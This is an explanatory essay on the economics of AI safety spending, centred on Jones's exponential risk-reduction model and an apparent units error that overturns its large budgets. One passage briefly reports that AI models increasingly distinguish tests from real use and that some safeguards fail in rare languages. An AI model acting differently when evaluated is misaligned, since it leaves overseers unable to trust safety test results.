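# How effectively safety spending reduces the risk of AI catastrophe

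## Risk, spending and the function that links them

AI safety spending is the money that governments, companies and donors put into making artificial intelligence less likely to do harm. Some of it goes toward preventing a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Economists have begun to work out how large that spending should be, and their answers all depend on how much the chance of catastrophe falls if a country spends, say, another $100 billion on AI safety.

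One percent of US GDP is a little over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The United States could therefore afford to spend $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of a year's output, but nobody knows how much that would reduce the risk. The money would be among the best purchases a government ever made if it lowered the risk by a full percentage point, and a waste if it lowered the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a point. Any model used to recommend a budget therefore needs a risk-reduction function, which gives the remaining risk for each amount of spending.

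### Probability and hazard

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period, since a ten percent chance over a year is a much greater danger than a ten percent chance over a century. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) converts hazard into probability. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A constant hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent that a catastrophe happens within the year. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in December matters only if the world got through November.

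Over one year, the cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal. Over ten years at the same monthly hazard, the cumulative hazard is 1.2 but the probability is about 70 percent. A phrase like "halves the risk" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to either number. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. If safety research halves the hazard in every month, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.69 and the probability falls to 50 percent, a reduction of only a third. When the risk is around 1 percent, the distinction hardly matters, because halving one number very nearly halves the other.

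Authors differ in the quantity they use and the event they study. Gan studies the monthly hazard of losing control over AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, studies extinction, treating it as a single draw at the end of a period of about ten years, so Jones's function returns a probability. An effectiveness figure from one model can't be used in the other without conversion.

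### Average effect, marginal effect and elasticity

Jones writes the risk as δ(x), where x is spending and δ falls as x rises. Any function with this property is a risk-reduction function, whatever its particular shape. The table below shows an invented example. With no spending, the chance of catastrophe over a decade is 10 percent. Spending can lower it by at most four percentage points, and each additional $100 billion removes half of what remains of those four points.

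| Total spending over the decade | Risk of catastrophe | Average fall per $100 billion so far | Fall from the next $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | – | 2 points |
| $100 billion | 8% | 2 points | 1 point |
| $200 billion | 7% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| $300 billion | 6.5% | 1.17 points | 0.25 points |

"Effectiveness" can refer to several things on this curve. The average effect is the total reduction in risk divided by total spending, which is 1.5 points per $100 billion once $200 billion has been spent. The marginal effect is the further reduction from spending a little more, and the next $100 billion from there removes only half a point. A government that has already spent $200 billion and is considering more should look at the marginal effect, because it has already achieved the earlier reductions.

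Elasticity expresses the marginal effect as the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. At $200 billion, a 1 percent rise is $2 billion. A smooth curve through these figures falls at that point by about 0.7 percentage points per $100 billion, so the extra $2 billion removes about 0.014 percentage points. That is 0.2 percent of the remaining 7 percentage points, so the elasticity is 0.2. For a first rough calculation about AI, Jones assumed an elasticity of at least 0.01 and put a question mark beside the figure.

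Economists like elasticities because they have no units, but this can mislead, because the cost of reducing risk also depends on the current levels of risk and spending. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and the elasticity is 0.2, so spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.02 of a percentage point. If the world spends $10 million on safety, that reduction costs another $100,000, which is a bargain. If the world spends $1 trillion, the same reduction costs another $10 billion.

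### What a reduction in risk is worth

A budget decision depends on both what a reduction in risk costs and what it is worth to the people it protects. For small changes in the risk of death, US agencies have a standard measure of that worth, called the value of a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists estimate it by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs or what they spend on smoke alarms.

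Jones applies the same arithmetic to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 per person. This is the person's willingness to pay, the most they would give up for the reduction. It exceeds a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty of them.

The $100,000 estimate is rough and probably low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The $100,000 estimate also applies the measure to a larger risk than usual. EPA rules typically lower people's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 1 percent risk is ten times that. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, the economists Ian Martin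 and Robert Pindyck describe the value of a statistical life as a local measure, and expect people to pay far more than it implies to escape a high probability of death. The news agency AP reported in January 2026 that the EPA would stop putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, but this does not change what people would pay to stay alive.

Even if we knew exactly how much people would pay to reduce a risk, that would set only an upper limit on what to spend. Someone might be willing to pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1 percent risk that no one knows how to eliminate. Consider the $100 billion again, which is roughly $300 for each of about 330 million Americans. At $10 million a life, it is worth spending $300 per person to reduce each person's risk of death by about 0.003 percentage points, or 3 in 100,000. So the spending pays for itself if it lowers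 the chance of extinction by at least that much. If the starting risk is 1 percent, the spending has to remove only about 1/330 of that risk.

This threshold is low, which largely explains why Jones arrives at budgets of several percent of GDP. But spending can still fall short of it. If the $100 billion lowers the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, Americans get $33 billion of protection, and if it doesn't lower the risk at all, they get none, however high the value of a statistical life. Jones therefore multiplies willingness to pay by a measure of effectiveness. In about a third of Jones's simulations, those where the risk is small or the technology for reducing it is weak, the best budget is zero.

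The bar applies to the marginal effect of spending. On the invented curve, a government that follows the bar would spend $1 trillion. The tenth $100 billion removes about 0.004 points, just enough to meet the bar, and the eleventh removes about 0.002, which is too little. The average over the first trillion is 0.4 points per $100 billion, about 130 times the bar, so someone who had measured only the average would wrongly conclude that the eleventh $100 billion was an excellent investment.

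Carl Shulman and Thornley carry out a full calculation of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They estimate that a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take $10 billion. They define a catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people. The result depends heavily on their assumption that the package lowers the probability of such an event by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, a deliberately low value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

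The population, the value of a life and the discount rate in this sum come from official statistics or guidance, but the 0.1 points come from a thought experiment. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds, as varied as our uncertainty about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the true number is 1 in 2,000, the package fails the test on the same cautious inputs. They believe that 1 in 200 is more accurate, and with that figure and less cautious inputs the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. However, this large margin depends partly on the 1 in 200 figure, which has no more data behind it than the 1 in 1,000.

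### Why nobody has observed the function

Around 41,000 people die on US roads in an average year, so if a new safety rule prevents a tenth of those deaths, the drop is visible in the count. There have been no AI catastrophes, so a fall in their risk can't be measured this way. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge the same difficulty for their wider category of catastrophe. No event on that scale has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the risk from a long-run frequency, let alone a change in the risk.

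Waiting for data doesn't help much either. Suppose a safety programme halves the chance of catastrophe over a decade, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of a decade without catastrophe is then 99 percent without the programme and 99.5 percent with it, so living through such a decade tells an observer almost nothing about whether the programme worked. A catastrophe would be more informative, but it may leave no one to learn from it.

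Researchers in other fields can measure effects on rare outcomes by comparing treated and untreated groups. Extinction would reach countries that spent heavily on safety and countries that spent nothing, so comparing them would not show whether the spending worked. Comparing years would not show this either, because governments and companies are likely to spend more on safety as AI systems grow more dangerous. Spending and risk would then rise together even if every dollar helped. The starting point of Jones's function, the risk with no mitigation at all, cannot be observed because people already do some safety work.

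That leaves indirect evidence, chiefly tests of whether particular safeguards work on particular systems. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the capabilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month, and that safeguards added after a model's initial training may not hold for every input. Some safeguards fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result in the laboratory may not carry over. In older safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet do this for AI. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise called the overall effectiveness of current safety measures uncertain. Even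 a reliable test result does not measure the risk of catastrophe, and Gan remarks that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

People disagree even about whether safety spending lowers or raises the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), asked what the paper assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The commenter added that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and would be very concerned if some government really did spend $100 billion a year. These accusations don't establish that the work increases risk, but the two sides have no agreed data that would settle the dispute.

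Governments have to set budgets anyway. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed to the harm.

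## What counts as safety spending and how much there is

In Jones's function δ(x), x is spending. Estimates of x depend heavily on which activities count as safety spending and on the unit of measurement. The most informative recent figures measure compute rather than money. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems.

### Compute and what it costs

The most direct figure is in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), where Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20. The company reports compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

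The 6 percent figure is a rough estimate. It is based on best-effort labels for a single week (Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026), and Anthropic does not normally assess its compute workload by workload. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Safety could therefore occupy well over 6 percent of the company's researchers while using 6 percent of its research chips.

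The accounts Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public allow a rough conversion into money. Gan takes two figures from them. Compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers. If the other 73 percent was all research, 6 percent of it is about $240 million a quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year, which is about 0.003 percent of US GDP. The true figure may be lower, since the 73 percent also covers free users and internal use. Even 6 percent of the entire bill would be only $1.3 billion a year.

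Safety's share is smaller when measured against a broader total. On the same assumptions, 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute is about 4.4 percent of all its compute. Using press reports, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. If 6 percent of training spending went to safety that year too, that was about $246 million, or 2.5 percent of total expenses. These estimates of safety spending exclude safety researchers' salaries.

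Safety spending can also grow rapidly while its share stays the same. Anthropic's compute bill quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, so a constant 6 percent would have meant four times as much money for safety. Whether that lowers the risk depends on whether safety research has to keep up with capability research or just needs more resources. Gan's main model assumes that progress in safety depends on its share of compute, and a 5 percent share then gives a 75 percent probability of losing control over AI. If progress depends on the amount of compute, the probability at the same 5 percent share is 59 percent. Both versions are assumptions, but the difference in their results shows that whether x is measured as a share or an amount can matter as much as how large it is.

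### Researchers and publications

Counting researchers would capture safety work that needs few chips. But headcount is becoming a worse measure as AI takes over more of the research. IT之家 reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Safety and capability teams might both have done far more work by the end of those six months without hiring anyone.

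Outsiders can count publications more easily than spending. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and others, estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, so it is weak evidence about any one company.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at each company separately. It collects the title and date of each research output and uses a language model to assign probabilities that the topic is safety, capabilities or something else. A title counts as safety if its safety probability rounds up to 1, and a regression estimates each company's safety share over time.

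This is a reasonable way to follow one company. Comparing companies is harder, because Google DeepMind's list is an index of papers, while the lists for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their websites' front pages. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that DeepMind's share reflects how its researchers spend their time better than the other two companies' shares do. Counting titles also ignores cost, so a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project. Companies have a commercial reason to publish their safety findings and keep their capability findings private, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published work than of all their work.

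### Services that customers give up

Society can also give up goods and services for safety without anyone spending money on it. Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace. Part of the loss fell on customers, who received services late or not at all. Economists call this forgone consumption, and a regulation that slows AI development causes the same kind of loss on a larger scale.

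Gan works through an example in which some of customers' compute moves to safety research while capability research keeps its half. Safety's share rises from 5 percent to 14.8 percent, and customers' share falls from 45 percent to 35.2 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value they get from it, because Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of compute. If value rose in proportion to compute, they would lose 22 percent of the value too. Gan measures this value with an index that has no dollar equivalent, so the loss cannot be added to the billion dollars above.

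Forgone consumption has no natural upper limit. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk of extinction cannot be brought to zero. Safety then means giving up everything the technology would have produced, even if nothing is spent on research.

### Telling safety work from capability work

Any figure for safety's share of compute, staff or publications depends on someone first deciding which work counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it less likely to do harm that nobody asked for, and also makes it a better product. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and product benefits in this way. A regulator would struggle to separate safety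 research from other research, especially because the company knows much more about the work.

Estimates of safety spending can depend heavily on whether they include projects that also advance capabilities. A company might devote 2 percent of its research compute to work that helps only safety, 4 percent to work that helps both safety and capabilities, and the rest to work that helps only capabilities. It could truthfully report a safety share of either 2 percent or 6 percent.

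Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would require the lower figure, because they count any compute that improves capabilities as capability work, regardless of its effect on safety. In their illustrative company, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research, and another 4 percent to running classifiers that detect misuse. The classifiers protect people but are not research, so including them would raise the company's safety share from 4 to 8 percent.

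Dean and Larsen want the classification so that governments can slow AI development, and that purpose shapes it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure, and they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss capability research. That is sensible for slowing development, where missing capability research is the worse mistake. But an economist who treated the remaining spending as safety spending would get a number that is too low, and would then overestimate what each dollar of safety spending achieves.

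The AI Futures Project proposes to avoid the judgement. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on "transparent" research, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. They would publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company could still use this compute to improve capabilities, but it would have little reason to, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. An auditor would mainly need to check that the company had published the work.

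The minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if companies used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute seemed to yield safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent. Companies that had to publish everything might keep their best models and code out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal therefore lets companies withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and lets researchers ask auditors for further exemptions.

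The duty to publish looks like a good answer to the enforcement problem, but it doesn't determine x. A company could meet the minimum with published work that makes nobody safer, so the compute it reported under the scheme would be an upper limit on its useful safety research.

### Pledges and proposed minimums

Gan recalls that in July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of its secured compute to aligning superintelligent AI over the following four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had already secured. If a company's compute quadruples in a year, as Anthropic's compute bill did, 20 percent of the original amount is 5 percent of the new total.

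In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The table applies their proposal and the AI Futures Project's to Anthropic's compute spending. It uses the spending rate from the second quarter of 2026 and counts 73 percent of that spending as research.

| Level | Share | Of what | Annual cost in compute at Anthropic |
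|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | about 6% | research compute | $1.0 billion |
| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 5% | all compute | $1.1 billion |
| Bengio, Hinton and co-authors, 2024 | at least 33% | research budgets | $5.4 billion |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum | 25% | all compute | $5.6 billion |

Demanding a third of research resources for safety is nearly the same as demanding a quarter of all resources, and either is more than five times Anthropic's estimate of its current level. The starting minimum is close to that level, although Anthropic would have to publish far more. In the main US agreement, the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and submit to independent audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

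### The distance to 1 percent of GDP

Even the most ambitious of these proposals is small relative to the economy. One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion, or fourteen times Anthropic's annual compute bill for all purposes. If companies had to spend at least 25 percent of their compute bills on safety, it would take about 56 companies with bills as large as Anthropic's to reach that amount.

Other companies, governments and charitable donors also pay for safety work. If together they spend ten times what Anthropic's safety compute costs, which is a generous assumption, the total is about $11 billion a year, or 0.035 percent of US GDP. Growiec and Prettner call the present level an "alarming underinvestment", and they may well be right. But they base this on how much a planner would pay to avoid extinction, which doesn't show how much protection the money would buy.

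Jones's recommended budgets run to several percent of GDP. Raising spending from $11 billion to just 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion, would multiply it by 28, and nobody has observed what safety spending does near that level. Suppose we knew that the elasticity of risk is 0.2 at today's spending. If it stayed at 0.2 up to 1 percent of GDP, spending that much would cut the risk roughly in half. If it stayed at 0.2 only until spending had quadrupled, and then fell to zero, the same budget would cut the risk by about a quarter, and $266 billion of it would be wasted. We couldn't tell which case was true from observations made at today's level of spending.

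## The exponential model behind budgets of several percent of GDP

Without such observations, Jones had to assume a curve and chose an exponential one, on which each extra dollar removes a fixed fraction of the risk that spending can still remove. With Jones's central values, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.9 trillion a year for the United States. The model is short enough to check by hand, and doing so reveals what looks like a units error large enough to reverse that result.

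### One period and one risk

Jones models a single typical person who has an income y over a period of T years. The person divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of the period there is one draw: humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x), or it survives and the person enjoys the rest of a life worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y.

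Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, and β is an annual discount factor slightly below 1. Jones calls the calculation selfish because V covers only the person's own remaining life, not future generations.

This setup leaves a lot out. All the spending comes before the draw, and nobody learns anything along the way that might change the plan. Income is fixed, so the person can buy safety but cannot choose to develop AI more slowly. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubted that safety spending and the pace of AI development can be chosen separately. He pointed out in his conference discussion of the paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development.

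### The condition for the best budget

An extra dollar of safety spending costs the person u′(c), the satisfaction that one more dollar of consumption would have given. It raises the chance of survival by −δ′(x), and survival is worth βV. At the best budget the cost and the benefit of the last dollar are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

If the cost is greater than the benefit even for the first dollar, the best budget is zero.

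Jones then rearranges this condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c · u′(c) leaves x/c on the left. Multiplying and dividing the right side by δ(x) then splits it into three factors:

x/c = [−δ′(x) · x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) · c)].

The three factors are, in order, the elasticity of risk, the risk that remains, and the value of the person's remaining life as a multiple of current consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then x/c equals s/(1 − s), which is close to s when s is small. So the budget share is roughly the product of the three factors.

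For a first estimate, Jones used an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180, which is about $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, or a budget of about 1.8 percent of GDP.

The only support the paper offers for the elasticity is that it "seems plausible" that 1 percent more spending would cut the probability of extinction by at least 0.01 percent. Jones has been tentative about the result too. In the January 2025 draft, Jones called a budget of at least 1.8 percent "likely optimal", but by March had changed this to "could be optimal". In slides from July 2025, Jones used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent, which also give 1.8 percent, then returned to the original pair in August. Because the elasticity changed tenfold between two talks without any new evidence, it is a placeholder.

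### The exponential curve

The condition above holds for any risk-reduction function. To get a definite budget, Jones had to pick one:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ0 + φ · δ0 · e^(−αNx).

δ0 is the risk with no safety spending, and φ, the removable share, is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. The first term is the risk that remains however much is spent. The second term is the removable risk, which shrinks exponentially as spending rises. N people each spend x, and α sets how quickly their combined spending reduces the risk. Only the product αN matters, so Jones sets N to 1.

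Since α is hard to think about directly, Jones derives it from the one-year effectiveness, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. If ξ is 0.5, the first year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk, the second removes half of the rest, and so on. The invented table earlier follows the same pattern, but there each halving took $100 billion, while here it takes a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion.

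The conversion is αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ). T appears because Jones measures spending as a share of the whole period's income, so one year's GDP is x = 1/T. If ξ is 0.5 and the period is ten years, αN is 6.93.

### Where the values come from

Jones starts from an extinction risk of 1 percent without any safety spending. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and calls the paper's range of 0 to 2 percent relatively conservative. The value of life is the usual $10 million, the period is ten years, and θ, which governs how fast satisfaction from consumption levels off, is 2. At that value, halving someone's consumption makes their last dollar of consumption matter four times as much to them.

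Both φ and ξ are set to 0.5. The paper defines them and gives the ranges it will consider, 0 to 1 for φ and 0 to 0.99 for ξ, but offers no study, survey or historical comparison for either. In the conclusion, Jones treats a ξ of 0.5 as a modest assumption, describing it as the case where spending is "not that effective". It is hard to see how anyone could know that, since even the generous estimate of $11 billion a year for all current safety spending is about 1/2,800 of a year's US GDP. Jones seems well aware of the lack of evidence, having ended the July slides by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of such spending.

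The curve also fits poorly with the first rough estimate. On an exponential curve, the elasticity shrinks towards zero as spending does. On the baseline curve, it falls from 0.275 at the baseline budget of 15.8 percent of GDP to about 0.001 at $11 billion a year. If that curve is right, the 0.01 that Jones suggested as a minimum is too high for current spending.

### The budgets that result

With these values, Jones solves the condition numerically. The table gives the baseline and most of the variations, each of which changes one assumption.

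| Case | Best budget, percent of GDP a year | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Removable share φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Removable share φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| One-year effectiveness ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| One-year effectiveness ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
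| Period of 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Period of 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population. Every budget in the table is above 5 percent of GDP, which Jones takes as a sign that the result is robust.

The variations are fairly mild, however, with ξ never below 0.2. Solving the printed equation for other values shows that the best budget falls from 7.2 percent of GDP at ξ = 0.2 to about 3.3 percent at 0.17, and reaches zero at about 0.15. It also reaches zero when φ falls to about 0.12. Jones notes in a footnote that spending responds very steeply to the main parameters. So whether society should spend trillions or nothing can depend on whether spending a year's GDP would remove a fifth or a seventh of the removable risk, and nobody can tell those two cases apart.

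Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was zero in 33 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with a zero budget fell to 13 percent.

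The simulations are less neutral about effectiveness than they look, because they treat every value of ξ between 0 and 0.99 as equally likely. This makes it about as likely that spending a year's GDP would remove more than half of the removable risk as less than half, and it leaves only a 10 percent chance that ξ is below 0.1. Someone who suspected that spending can do very little to reduce the risk would choose a different distribution and get many more zeros.

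### Why better safety spending can mean a smaller budget

In the table, the best budget is 7.2 percent of GDP when ξ is 0.2, 15.8 percent when it is 0.5, and 12.5 percent when it is 0.8. The drop from 15.8 to 12.5 percent seems odd at first, since people usually buy more of something when it works better.

When ξ is very low, even the first dollar removes too little risk to be worth its cost, so the best budget is zero. As ξ rises, more spending becomes worthwhile and the best budget grows. But more effective spending also uses up the removable risk sooner, leaving less for further spending to remove. At ξ = 0.2, the best budget removes only 15 percent of the removable risk. At ξ = 0.8, a budget smaller than the baseline removes 87 percent. If ξ were 0.99, the best budget would be about 6.9 percent of GDP and would remove 96 percent.

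With the other assumptions fixed, the printed equation gives its largest budget, 15.9 percent of GDP, when the effectiveness ξ is about 0.47. Jones's baseline of 0.5 gives 15.8 percent, which is close to the maximum rather than a midpoint. There is no sign that Jones chose 0.5 for that reason, and one half is a natural guess for an unknown fraction.

By contrast, the best budget keeps growing as the removable share, φ, rises, because spending can then remove more risk without using it up any sooner. The best budget is 5.9 percent of GDP at φ = 0.2, 15.8 percent at 0.5 and 20.8 percent at 0.8.

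### Checking the units

Neither Jones nor the paper's two discussants compare the baseline budget with its benefits in dollars, so the arithmetic below has no published source. It uses only Jones's figures.

At baseline, the removable risk is half a percentage point. At $10 million per life, eliminating all of it would be worth $50,000 per person, which is therefore the most anyone should pay. The paper's own estimate is close to that, at 60 percent of a year's GDP. But a budget of 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and it eliminates only two-thirds of the removable risk, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person.

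In the August 2025 slides, Jones says that at baseline, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even if we count only the $56,000 of annual consumption, the spending costs more than the reduction is worth. The same is true of a smaller budget, even though the first dollars reduce the risk most. Spending 1 percent of a year's GDP, or $850 per person, lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth $345.

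The $100 billion example gives the same result. That sum has to lower the risk by about 3 in 100,000 to be worth its cost, but on Jones's baseline curve the first $100 billion lowers it by only about 1.1 in 100,000. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, the best budget on this curve is zero, so there must be an error in the derivation of the 15.8 percent figure.

The March draft appears to measure the two sides of the condition in different units. Spending is a share of the whole period's income, which is why one year's GDP is x = 1/T. But the value of life, 180, is in years of consumption. For a ten-year period it should be 18, because 180 years of consumption is 18 periods' worth. Using 180 would make the benefit of safety spending ten times too large relative to its cost.

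The mismatch is easiest to see in Jones's approximation of the best budget, which is willingness to pay minus 1/(ξT). At baseline this is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. But the 0.60 is a fraction of one year's GDP, while the 0.20 is a fraction of ten years' GDP. As a share of ten years' GDP, the willingness to pay is 0.06. Subtracting 0.20 then gives −0.14, which means the person should spend nothing.

The 15.8 percent of GDP is spent every year for ten years. The paper reports that the baseline budget removes 67 percent of the removable risk, which takes all ten years of spending. A one-off payment of 15.8 percent of a single year's GDP would have a reasonable cost, about $13,000 per person, but on Jones's curve it would remove only about 10 percent of the removable risk.

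The result does not seem to have changed when the University of Chicago Press published the paper as a book chapter. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek still give Jones's baseline as around 16 percent of GDP in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. In January 2026 Gilson repeated the 8 percent average from the simulations without mentioning a correction. Lashkari's slides state the condition in dollars, with a dollar of spending per person expected to lower the risk by 1 in 10 million. They list the baseline budget as 0.16 × $86,000, but do not specify how many years of such payments it takes to get that reduction.

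### What survives when the units match

Jones reduces the value of life to about 120 years of consumption at baseline, because the person will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because of discounting. With that figure and matching units, the first dollar pays only if

−ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ0 × 120 > 1.

At baseline the left side is about 0.42, so a dollar of safety spending buys about 42 cents of benefit. With the other values fixed, spending is worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent, or when ξ is above about 0.81. Raising φ alone is not enough, because the left side would be only 0.83 even if all of the risk were removable.

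The next table compares the two versions. The last two rows use the survey medians that Jones cites instead of the paper's 1 percent.

| Case | Best budget, equation as printed | Best budget, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Removable share φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 0 |
| One-year effectiveness ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5% | 4.9% |
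| Initial risk 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

All of Jones's variations that ignore future generations now give a budget of zero. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, about 85 percent of runs give zero, up from 33 percent. When the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, about half of the runs give zero.

The correction undermines the paper's most striking claim, that a purely selfish population facing a 1 percent risk should spend several percent of GDP. Large budgets could still be right. At a 10 percent risk, the best budget is again the original 15.8 percent of GDP, because the higher risk exactly cancels the correction. People who care about the next generation as well as themselves should spend almost 5 percent even at a 1 percent risk. But these budgets assume that φ and ξ are 0.5, and the correction makes that guess more important. At a 5 percent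 risk, the best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP if ξ is 0.5 and zero if it is 0.2.

Jones's first rough estimate also shrinks by a factor of ten, from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent. That is about $56 billion a year, or five times the generous estimate of current spending. The exponential curve doesn't justify even that, because its elasticity at that budget is about 0.006, not 0.01, and keeps falling as the budget falls. A curve whose elasticity stayed at 0.01 would justify it, so at low budgets, whether any spending is justified can depend on the choice of curve.

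### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also argues for large budgets without relying on the exponential curve. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, and Jones puts its mortality risk at around 0.3 percent. Americans responded by staying at home and closing businesses, which cost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones suggests that they might therefore reasonably give up a similar amount for an AI risk that many experts think is at least as large.

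The comparison is good evidence that people will accept large economic losses to avoid death. They might have accepted even larger ones. In a 2020 paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. However, Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

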